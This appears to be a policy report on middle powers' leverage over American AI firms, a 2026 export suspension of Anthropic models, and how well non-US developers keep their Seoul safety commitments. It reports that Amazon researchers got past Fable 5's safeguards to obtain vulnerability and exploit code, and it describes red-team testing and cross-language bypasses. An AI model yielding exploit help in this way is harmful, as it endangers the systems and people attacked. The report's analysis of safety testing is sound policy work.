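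The United States most likely did not obtain safety testing because it did not ask for it. The UAE gave up Chinese hardware and is at least considering whether to give up control of its leading AI company, and testing a model would be a much smaller concession than either. But the Trump administration cares more about China and investment than about safety, and it opposes international rules on AI. Emirati negotiators would also expect a concession in return for safety tests. Officials could still ask for tests as part of the decision on G42, which is due in April. They would not need to change the rule, because the standard BIS has set, American national security and foreign policy, is broad enough to cover such a request.

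## What leverage do these states have themselves?

The United States can withhold finished models as well as chips, and in June 2026 it withheld a model for the first time. For nearly three weeks no customer anywhere could use Claude Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, and allied governments could do little except ask for access to be restored. Middle powers control things that American AI companies need, including memory chips, money, electricity and customers. So far they have used these to get chips and investment, and hardly ever to get a say in the rules that AI developers follow.

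### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only members of Project Glasswing could use it, to find and fix software flaws. About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. They worked in energy, water, health and telecommunications, and some were in India and South Korea.

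Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that suspended access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), the company had ninety minutes to comply, and the US government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

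Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, while its older models kept working. The company complied with the directive but disputed the reason for it. In its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 120 security specialists also objected to the directive in an open letter. If the tests were right, the order denied foreigners something they could get from a Chinese company anyway.

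On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding work more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reserved the right to reassess if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026)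 reports that Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Allied governments spent those weeks asking for exemptions. Britain lobbied the White House over the first weekend, and *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the answer was "zero chance". The UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this did not earn Britain an exemption. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

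G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, and the heads of the main AI companies joined them for lunch on the last day. The summit produced nothing binding, but the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use restricted models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Emmanuel Macron argued nobody would buy American AI if it could be switched off at any moment. Narendra Modi, attending as a guest, shared this worry and wanted democracies to have unrestricted access so that they could protect critical infrastructure. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two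 companies' chiefs proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules and that Canada agreed.

The pressure may have helped, since the controls ended thirteen days after the summit. But every known term of the settlement was between Anthropic and the US government, and no ally got a promise about future controls. The administration also had a domestic reason to settle quickly, because American customers had lost the model too, but it may not have that reason next time. According to Mondaq, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the suspension so that it could collect data on users' nationality. With that data it could obey a similar order by blocking only foreigners.

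Britain also had a setback in the autumn. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, at first only for vetted American organisations, and for the first time did not give the British institute a new model before release. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that some officials suspected that an American request was behind the decision but could not confirm it, and that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

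Later in September, the Trump administration asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It had also set up a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about how the programme works.

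Anton Leicht, who is also sceptical about middle-power regulation, argues in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the allies misread what had happened. In his account, American officials were worried about domestic cybersecurity, used export controls because they were the quickest option, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. If he is right, unstated leverage is not much use. South Korea's memory factories could not deter officials who weren't thinking about South Korea at all. A government would have to make its leverage explicit beforehand, in a contract or a public warning.

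### What could they withhold?

An asset gives a state leverage if withdrawing it would hurt American companies or the American government before it hurt the owner too badly. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Asset | Who would lose by its withdrawal | How soon | Has its owner used it to get a say in AI rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean memory chips | Nvidia and other chip designers, then most AI developers | Months | No known case |
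| Gulf capital | AI companies and data-centre builders that need new funds | Months to years | No; the UAE used it to get chips |
| Gulf electricity and sites | American companies that rent or plan capacity there | Days for running sites, years for planned ones | No; the UAE used them to get chips |
| Indian users | Companies that sell AI to the public | A day for the users, years for most of the revenue | Briefly, in March 2024 |
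| Indian engineers | AI laboratories and the firms that install their products | Years | No known case |
| The EU's market | Any company that sells there | Months | Yes, through the AI Act |

South Korea's memory chips are the hardest of these states' assets to replace. An AI chip has to read a model's weights from memory over and over, so designers surround the processor with stacks of very fast "high-bandwidth" memory. At 16-bit precision, the weights of MBZUAI's largest K2 Horizon model take up about 750 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of four or five Nvidia B200s. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest. If South Korea stopped exporting it, Nvidia could keep building chips until its stocks ran out, but Micron could not make up the difference quickly because a new memory factory takes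 years to build.

A ban on memory exports would also hurt South Korea. Chips are its largest export, it relies on American troops for its defence, and its memory factories use American equipment that Washington can also control. The B200s that the science ministry lends to Korean developers come from Nvidia, the first company such a ban would hit. There is no report that Seoul brought up memory when Korean organisations lost access to Mythos 5. Leicht doubts that South Korea would reliably join a coalition against American wishes, because it needs the security guarantee.

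A smaller demand would be more believable than an embargo. Chatham House advises states with a speciality to offer it to frontier companies in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. South Korea, for example, could encourage its memory makers to prioritise customers that let its safety institute test their models before release. That would give South Korea a say over safety on terms American companies might accept. But it would have to persuade SK Hynix and Samsung, which have their own reasons not to annoy Nvidia.

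The Netherlands has an even stronger position than South Korea but has not used it this way. The industry's best-known chokepoint is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. So far the Dutch government has used this leverage mainly to serve an American policy, keeping the machines from China since 2019, largely at American urging.

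Gulf money has bought more than any other asset on the list. Chatham House says the UAE used its capital, energy and location to win "substantial concessions", including a place in the American data-centre network and access to advanced models. The June directive makes that access to models less certain, since it applied to any foreign national and made no known exception for Emiratis. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI fund, has invested in OpenAI, but a shareholder can't take its money back when it dislikes a decision, so its influence comes mainly from the next round of funding. Anthropic was worth close to a trillion dollars in September, according to Minval Politika, and was then preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make it less dependent on any one sovereign fund. An investor could still make independent safety testing a condition of new money, but no Gulf fund is known to have done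 so.

Electricity and land give a state leverage because frontier developers need sites faster than grids can connect them. A host government could cut the power to a running data centre in minutes, but its tenants could move much of the work elsewhere if they had spare capacity, and none would come back. Refusing to approve new capacity would do less damage to the host's reputation, but would take years to hurt anyone. Developers also have other places to build, and Leicht names Australia, Canada and Norway as attractive hosts.

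The war with Iran weakened the Gulf states' bargaining position. Iran struck data centres in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026, and a government can't hide or move a site of several gigawatts. A developer with machines elsewhere can resume an interrupted training run from its last checkpoint, so a sensible customer will now want a backup outside the region, which makes the Gulf site easier to give up. The strikes also made the UAE more dependent on American weapons and air defence, leaving it poorly placed to threaten an American company. The UAE got easier access to chips in return for its help in the fighting, and would find it hard to win similar concessions in negotiations about AI.

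India has shown that it is willing to close its market. In June 2020, after a border clash with China, it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, and TikTok lost one of its largest groups of users overnight. An American AI company would lose a huge number of users just as fast if India banned it. It would lose little income at first, because few Indian users pay much, so its main loss would be future customers.

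India is the only one of the four states that has tried to use access to its market to control which AI models people could use. On 1 March 2024 its information technology ministry told large platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested models to Indian users. Developers and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the requirement. The protests came largely from India's own technology industry, and foreign companies barely had to respond.

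Indian engineers are valuable to American companies, but the Indian government doesn't control them. It can't recall the ones who work in California. Those in India work for companies with their own interests, such as Tata Consultancy Services. According to Anthropic, Tata will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and use it to build products for banks and hospitals. The deal gives Anthropic a reason to care about India, but also gives a large Indian employer a reason to oppose any quarrel. The June directive showed how much the laboratories depend on foreign staff, because it barred some of Anthropic's own employees from using the company's newest models.

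The European Union is the exception in the last column of the table, because companies must follow its AI Act to sell there. Chatham House counts such regulatory leadership as a source of national standing in its own right, along with chips and cheap energy. But the Act didn't protect Europe in June, because it regulates companies that want to sell there and can't force them to sell against their own government's orders. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted by The Decoder, suggests that Europe secure access through contracts linked to data-centre investment and back them with credible trade threats. None of the four states could do this as well as the EU, but the UAE has the investment and India has at least some of the market.

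### Which strategy would have helped in June?

A cut-off like the one in June is a fair test of the strategies researchers have proposed. Services built on Fable 5 needed another model by the next morning. A power company using Mythos 5 to look for flaws needed a model just as good at finding them, which is a much more expensive problem to solve.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) made the least expensive proposal, four months before the suspension. It argued that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A state needs no frontier model of its own for this, only good access to someone else's. But the more closely a country had followed this advice with Fable 5, the more it lost in the suspension on 12 June. The advice still makes sense for a government that avoids building a service around a single model.

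Alignment with a superpower is meant to secure that access. Chatham House presents the UAE as the model case, "a valued partner, not a vassal state", but warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. It recommends written agreements that guarantee access and say when either side may suspend it. Such an agreement would have helped Britain, which could appeal only to a good relationship. It is unclear whether Washington would honour such a clause in an emergency, and Leicht thinks economic interests don't really bind the current administration. A notice period might still help a little, since even two weeks' warning would let a hospital change suppliers.

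Hedging did better in the test. A hedging state buys from several countries and keeps its own capacity for the most sensitive work. Japan, Chatham House's example, uses Nvidia hardware and American clouds, works with domestic companies such as SoftBank, and invests in Japanese-language models for government services. The morning after the directive, such a state could have moved ordinary work to another company's model, or to one of Anthropic's older ones, which stayed available. It could also have fallen back on an open-weight model that it ran itself. The main burden of hedging is on staff. Officials have to write contracts that stop suppliers locking them in, and engineers have to keep systems from different countries working together. Chatham House adds that American, Chinese and European partners may all come to distrust a customer who buys from everyone.

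Brookings proposes a collective version, in which middle powers preserve their choice of technology partly through reciprocal procurement while still taking part in Pax Silica. For example, India might buy services from Upstage and South Korea might buy speech technology from Sarvam, so that both companies have large enough customers to stay in business. The states would need to accept somewhat weaker products. This would be good insurance for translation or public services, but it would not have helped the organisations that had been using Mythos 5, because none of these developers made anything similar.

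How much a cut-off harms a state therefore depends on the gap between the best models and the alternatives. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium" and combines it with the speed of progress to get four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group has systems that others can't copy, and the United States has the means and the motive to restrict them. Governments might get limited access while the public gets none. If the premium is small, a state can replace an American model with a cheap or open one, and an order like June's loses most of its effect.

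Events in June 2026 fit more than one of these scenarios. The premium was zero on the tasks in Amazon's report, if Anthropic's tests were right, but the premium on Mythos 5's broader ability to find and exploit flaws was large enough that three G7 leaders publicly pleaded for access. Winter-Levy recommends looking for chokepoints in the supply chain, because they are valuable in nearly every scenario and most valuable in the worst one. This is good advice for South Korea, which already has a chokepoint, but less useful to Saudi Arabia or India, because chokepoints take a long time to build. Taiwan started investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and TSMC, its main chipmaker, has operated since 1987.

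A state can also lose a chokepoint by mistake. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, and Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss for Britain. DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, sat next to Trump at the G7 lunch as the head of an American company's AI division. Chatham House wants governments to have the power to block such acquisitions. If G42 becomes an American company to keep its access to chips, the UAE will have given up a similar asset deliberately.

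States that can't afford to build advanced AI alone can pool their resources. *Capability club*, a February 2026 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposes that the EU start a club with partners such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would fund research into alternatives to current AI methods, share supercomputers, and offer the results to poorer countries as a third choice besides American and Chinese products. The EU would contribute its planned "gigafactories", a €20 billion programme of facilities with up to 100,000 advanced chips.

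That many chips would change what the members could train. At the speed assumed earlier for the Korean allocation, 100,000 B200s would reach California's threshold for a frontier model in

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second) ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

or about thirteen days, compared with three and a half years for South Korea's thousand chips. They would draw around 200 megawatts, which is 4% of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. Computing power on this scale is therefore within reach of a group of rich states, and of the UAE alone. Leading developers have probably moved well past the threshold by now, however, and they have years of unpublished experience that a new club would lack. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen told the Science Media Center that Mistral, Europe's best developer, had "fallen far behind" over two years, as The Decoder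 reports.

The chips would most likely be American, so the club would still depend on the United States for replacements. The proposal also has the club begin with development and perhaps turn to governance later, because ECFR thinks most middle powers care more about innovation than regulation. ECFR is probably right about what would attract India and Japan, but governments would then agree on safety rules only after spending billions on a model they were eager to release. It would be easier for them to agree on a few tests at the start, before any of them had a product to protect.

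Leicht takes the idea much further in *The Moonshot*. His argument has two premises: the best AI systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and the United States will be too volatile for anyone to rely on. If both are true, a country either owns a frontier system or is at the mercy of those who do. He acknowledges that followers might do well enough, that Washington might become more predictable, or that a new technical approach might let others catch up. He invites readers to take the essay either as a plan or as proof that it can't be done.

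He thinks no single middle power could pay for the project, and that the United States would press members on trade and security or offer one of them a better deal to leave. He therefore wants members to commit most of their money, staff and computing power in advance, in a way they can't easily reverse. His likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. He limits his list to liberal democracies aligned with the West, and it doesn't include India, the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The project would therefore begin without any of the four states or the Gulf's money.

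For the four states, hedging for ordinary services and bargaining for early access to the best models would be a better use of money over the next few years than a frontier programme, which would cost more than all the other strategies together. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin would disagree. He told the Science Media Center that Europe must develop and run its own capable models because Washington can shut off American ones at any time. The need for capable models looks stronger for cyberdefence than for most other uses, where weaker models will do. His claim about a shutoff had good support in June, and somewhat less by October, when Washington backed down over British testing. A frontier programme would have passed the June test completely, but only if it had started years earlier.

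Some joint ventures already exist, though they are much smaller than Leicht's project. One is the planned Emirati-funded supercomputer in India, which will be subject to Indian data rules. In May 2025 MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announced plans for a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, which would let the UAE own computing capacity beyond the reach of Iranian drones. In November 2025 France and Germany launched a Frontier AI Initiative to raise public and private money for research breakthroughs, backed by thirty leading researchers, according to ECFR.

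The Indian supercomputer would have passed at least half of the June test, because it could run Sarvam's or MBZUAI's models whatever the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to do. Its owners also decide who may use it and for what. India could add a safety test to its data rules, and the Emirati partners would have to accept the test or invest elsewhere.

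## Do their developers keep the safety commitments they signed?

Six developers from middle powers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to test their most advanced models for severe risks and to hold back any model they could not make safe. By December 2025, three of the six (G42, Naver and Cohere) had published the safety frameworks they promised, and only G42's contained thresholds. Most of the developers in the four national programmes never signed.

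### What the signatories promised

Britain and South Korea announced the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, with sixteen signatories. Each agreed to publish a framework on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. According to AGORA's copy of the text (2024), from an online archive of AI policy documents, a signatory would:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training
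2. set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them
3. say how it would keep risks below the thresholds, including how it would secure unreleased weights
4. say what it would do if a model crossed a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying the model at all

Signatories also promised to assign staff and money to this work and to tell the public how they were doing it. If publishing details would be dangerous or reveal trade secrets, they would share them instead with trusted parties, including their home government, defined as that of the country where the developer has its headquarters. The text contains no penalties and no provision for anyone to check compliance.

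The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". No developer in the four programmes has built such a model. Under a literal reading, the Technology Innovation Institute could release a new Falcon model without testing it and not break the commitments, although it would still have to publish a safety framework.

A worse flaw in this definition is that what it covers changes as the best models improve. MBZUAI's K2 Horizon is well behind the best models of 2026 but almost certainly ahead of the best models of May 2024, when ministers met in Seoul. A capability that worried them then has not become safer just because newer models have more of it.

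The six middle-power signatories are G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, none of them from a middle power. MLex (2025) names them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

No Indian or Saudi developer is on the list of signatories. Humain could not have been, because it was founded three months after the last additions. Sarvam AI, MBZUAI, and four developers from South Korea's national contest (LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif) have not signed either. Of the recent models from the four programmes, only the Falcon models come from a signatory.

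### What the frameworks contain

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the frameworks in an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The index recorded that the Technology Innovation Institute and Mistral had published no framework and that Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. The twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published ten months after the deadline, still included none from these three developers. METR checks each framework for nine elements, such as thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development.

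| Signatory | Dangers named | Thresholds | When it tests | Who decides | METR's elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Biological threats, offensive cybersecurity | Yes | Throughout a model's life | A board of four G42 officials oversees | 9 of 9 |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | No | Every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Naver's board or its risk management committee | 5 of 9 |
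| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code | No | No schedule | The Chief Scientist | 4 of 9 |
| Samsung | On-device framework only | | | | |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No framework by December 2025 | | | | |
| Mistral AI | No framework by December 2025 | | | | |

G42's framework has every element on METR's list, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It starts with two thresholds. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a weapon, or help to design new weapons that could do far more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks that could cause "critical damage", which METR quotes without a definition. On its website, G42 mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible later additions.

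G42 first runs the model on public and in-house benchmarks for the danger in question. If the model does worse than another organisation's model that evaluators have firmly placed below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This is a sensible way for a smaller developer to save effort, as long as the benchmark measures the right skill and somebody has tested the other model properly. It becomes less useful as the leading models cross the threshold, because fewer strong models are left to compare against.

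If the benchmarks don't settle the question, G42 evaluates the model more deeply. Testers fine-tune it, give it software tools and try to overcome its refusals, so they can see what a determined user could get out of it. G42 says it "may" test a model made for Arabic or Hindi in that language. A requirement would be better, since a model can refuse a request in English and answer the same one in Arabic.

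A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger protection of two kinds, each with four levels. Deployment levels cover what users can get the model to do. At deployment level 2, even a determined user should not be able to get reliable weapons advice or automate a powerful cyberattack. Security levels cover theft of the model's weights. At security level 2, criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups should be highly unlikely to obtain them.

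Level 1 requires nothing new, and G42 describes security level 1 as suitable for open release. Security level 2 rules out open release, because a terrorist group could then download the weights. G42 has therefore in effect promised not to publish the weights of any model that crosses either threshold. This is the most important promise in any of the middle-power frameworks, and Naver and Cohere would have to set thresholds before they could make a similar one.

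If G42 can't reach the deployment level a model needs, it has to restrict the release, though it might still be able to sell to chosen customers. If it can't reach the security level, it has to pause further work on the model's capabilities. G42 has only sketched levels 3 and 4 so far, and its descriptions of security at those two levels are nearly identical. It plans to define the thresholds for higher levels once a model has reached the first ones.

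G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all of this. Its members are the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. The board investigates possible breaches and reports serious ones to the Executive Leadership Committee. That committee also approves changes to the framework, so executives who want to release a model can change a rule that would prevent it. An outside reviewer is supposed to examine the framework once a year.

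At Naver, a working group chooses which problems to bring to the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Naver says it should deploy a system only if the safeguards have worked, but it has no thresholds for unacceptable risk and has not committed to halting development. Its rule for extra tests uses training compute as a rough measure of performance gains.

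Cohere's framework is mostly about security for business customers. The chief executive delegates the final decision on releases to the Chief Scientist, who bases it on evaluations and tests. The framework falls short of the commitments Cohere signed in Seoul because it sets no thresholds for serious harms such as child sexual exploitation and malware, and no conditions for cancelling a release.

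### What the raters found

The French non-profit SaferAI has published the most detailed ratings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 100% means that its treatment is exemplary (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

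Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with G42 and Naver between them. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, so companies could avoid much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use in the industry.

METR's full marks for G42 are compatible with low scores like these, because METR checks whether a framework includes an element, while SaferAI rates how fully the framework specifies it. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. G42's term "critical damage" has the same problem. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on using internal auditors.

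These ratings have two limitations. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. METR and SaferAI also both helped G42 write its framework, as the company acknowledges, so neither is a fully independent judge of it.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had kept the Seoul promise by 10 February 2025. No company got more than a B−, and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, which lists Mistral among those that fell short. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes a better-known index, but its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) covered only seven developers, all American or Chinese. Zhipu AI, one of the seven, had signed in Seoul and got an F for its safety framework.

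Ratings work mainly by embarrassing companies in front of recruits, investors and regulators. This edition of the best-known index left out every Emirati and Korean company, so those developers face less of that pressure.

### From paper to practice

G42 published its framework on time and presented it at the Paris summit. It gave itself six months to set up its committees and basic security, and another six for larger safeguards and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also promised an annual public report and published the first, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), that October.

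According to the report, a team has to assess a project's risks before it starts building and again before release, when it should also run adversarial tests. Frontier models go to a special committee. A separate review committee can halt a project "in extreme cases", and a project doesn't go ahead if its team can't reduce the risks. By the time of the report, 92% of full-time staff had completed basic training in AI risks and ethics.

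However, the report gives no biological or cyber test results for any named model, which outsiders would need to tell whether G42 had applied its thresholds. Much of the rest is about the future. G42 says it "will conduct" annual external audits, and describes its highest oversight body, the Executive Council, as "ready to actively engage", which suggests the council had not yet done much. The report also lists autonomous decision-making as a third danger with its own threshold, although the framework has thresholds for only two. This may just be loose drafting, but outsiders can't check that a company has kept to a threshold without knowing whether it exists.

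G42's X-Risks Leaderboard is an open platform that measures how risky different models are in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to Fast Company Middle East. The leaderboard could supply the comparisons that G42's first round of tests relies on, and smaller developers could use it too.

Three recent releases show that these promises cover little of the national programmes. The first is MBZUAI's K2 Horizon, from September 2026. MBZUAI did not sign in Seoul, and G42's framework applies only to G42's own models, even though the university and the company are in the same city and founded a responsible AI foundation together. Under G42's rules, MBZUAI would have had to either point to a stronger model that evaluators had already cleared or evaluate its own more deeply. Its largest model did well on the university's own programming tests, so assuming it was weak at everything related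 to hacking would have been risky.

MBZUAI makes up for some of this by publishing its training data and checkpoints, so anyone can search the data for dangerous material and see when during training a skill appeared. No closed developer allows this. But outsiders could start these checks only once the weights were public, too late for a bad result to stop the release.

Falcon-Emirati, from October 2026, is the only one of the three models whose developer signed the commitments. It is a small model that specialises in Emirati dialect, so it is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon and would probably pass G42's first round of tests. The Technology Innovation Institute needs a framework more for its future models, and it would be easier to write one now, before the institute has a powerful model that it is impatient to release.

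SK Telecom, which never signed the safety commitments, released A.X K2 with open weights in July 2026. It built the model for a national contest that does not score safety separately, although the expert judges could consider it. The science ministry could require every finalist to pass tests for biological and cyber risks. Because the ministry supplies the teams' chips, this requirement would influence Korean developers more than another voluntary pledge would.

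### Who else can test the models?

A company's account of its own tests is weak evidence, so it matters a lot whether outsiders can repeat the tests. The network of public testing institutes that leaders agreed on in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

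In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American governments had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name is clumsy but accurate, since the network works on testing methods and does not approve or reject models.

The network's first three joint tests were all partly about whether institutes in different countries could get comparable results:

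- In November 2024, British, American and Singaporean experts tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They looked at its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a given text.
- In early 2025, Singapore's institute led a test of two open-weight models in ten languages. The teams used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Both people and AI models graded the answers.
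- Later in 2025 the members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The teams concentrated on how to run such tests and put less weight on the models' scores.

The language test matters most for the national programmes. In that test, safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the reliability of the AI graders also varied by language. A developer therefore can't assume that English safety test results apply to a model for Korean or Arabic speakers. The ten languages tested included Korean and Telugu, but not Arabic or Hindi, in which G42 and several Indian developers work.

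Singapore has done more in the network than its size suggests. Its institute, at Nanyang Technological University, develops evaluation tools and common best practices. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, was encouraged in September 2026 when OpenAI highlighted the institute in an article on safety standards. Singapore has no large national model, so other governments can more easily accept it as a neutral tester.

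South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. The new institute took part in the later joint tests and is the obvious organisation to test the contest's finalists. India announced an institute in January 2025 and planned to spread its work across universities and other partners. India was not a founding member of the network, which is a loss because few countries have as many languages in which to test a model.

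Schwab and colleagues studied twenty middle-power jurisdictions and found that almost every evaluation body could only advise, with no power to act on its findings. If an institute discovers that a model gives good advice on making a virus, it may still have to rely on the developer to delay the release. It may also not see the model before release. Anthropic, for example, launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute early access.

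The UAE was not a founding member of the network either. Ray and colleagues describe a federal council for AI, an Abu Dhabi council of government and industry leaders, and more than fifty chief AI officers in public bodies. The officers are supposed to address risks in their own departments, but their authority varies. None of these is an independent institute that tests new models for dangerous capabilities. A 2026 index that Ray and colleagues cite puts the UAE in its fourth tier, partly because independent oversight is weak.

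Saudi Arabia is not known to have such an institute either. The Saudi Data and AI Authority is the natural candidate, but it built the first ALLaM models and would be evaluating its own models. Money is not the obstacle in either country, since Kenya, which is far poorer, was one of the network's founders.

### Does state ownership help?

In principle, a state that owns a developer can enforce a promise more easily than a regulator can, because it can replace the managers without a new law or a court case. The Emirati government could instruct the Technology Innovation Institute to publish a framework and tell MBZUAI to adopt G42's. A state owner can also wait several months for test results, while a start-up might run out of money.

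The state usually wants a model released as much as its developer does. UAE officials present Falcon and K2 as proof of what the country can achieve, and a failed safety test would embarrass them too. The Seoul commitments make this problem worse because they rely on the home government to see what a company won't show the public. The UAE government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, and G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser, so an official who found a serious problem at G42 might have to report it to the company's own chairman.

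The six signatories' records show no clear link between who owns a developer and whether it keeps its commitments. G42, which is partly state-owned, has the most complete framework, while the fully state-owned Technology Innovation Institute had none by December 2025. Among the private companies, Naver's framework is middling, Cohere's is poor, and Mistral had none. Six cases are too few to prove anything, but they do not suggest that private developers keep their commitments better.

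G42's record may be better explained by its need to impress foreign suppliers and investors. In 2024 and 2025 it wanted American chips, and Microsoft had invested on condition that G42 followed agreed standards of responsible AI. A thorough safety framework was an easy way to look trustworthy. The Technology Innovation Institute mostly makes small models and had less to gain from one. If this is right, G42's suppliers and customers are better placed than its owners to ask for the missing test results, and could require them in the next contract.

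## What does the law require of their developers?

Most developers in the four national programmes never promised to test their models for severe risks, and domestic law does not require them to. A South Korean statute sets special duties for very powerful models, but its threshold is far above any model a Korean developer is likely to have trained. India relies on voluntary guidelines, and the Gulf governments rely on policy papers and on owning the developers. The law most likely to apply to these developers is the European Union's AI Act, which covers anyone who offers a model in the EU.

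### Twenty jurisdictions compared

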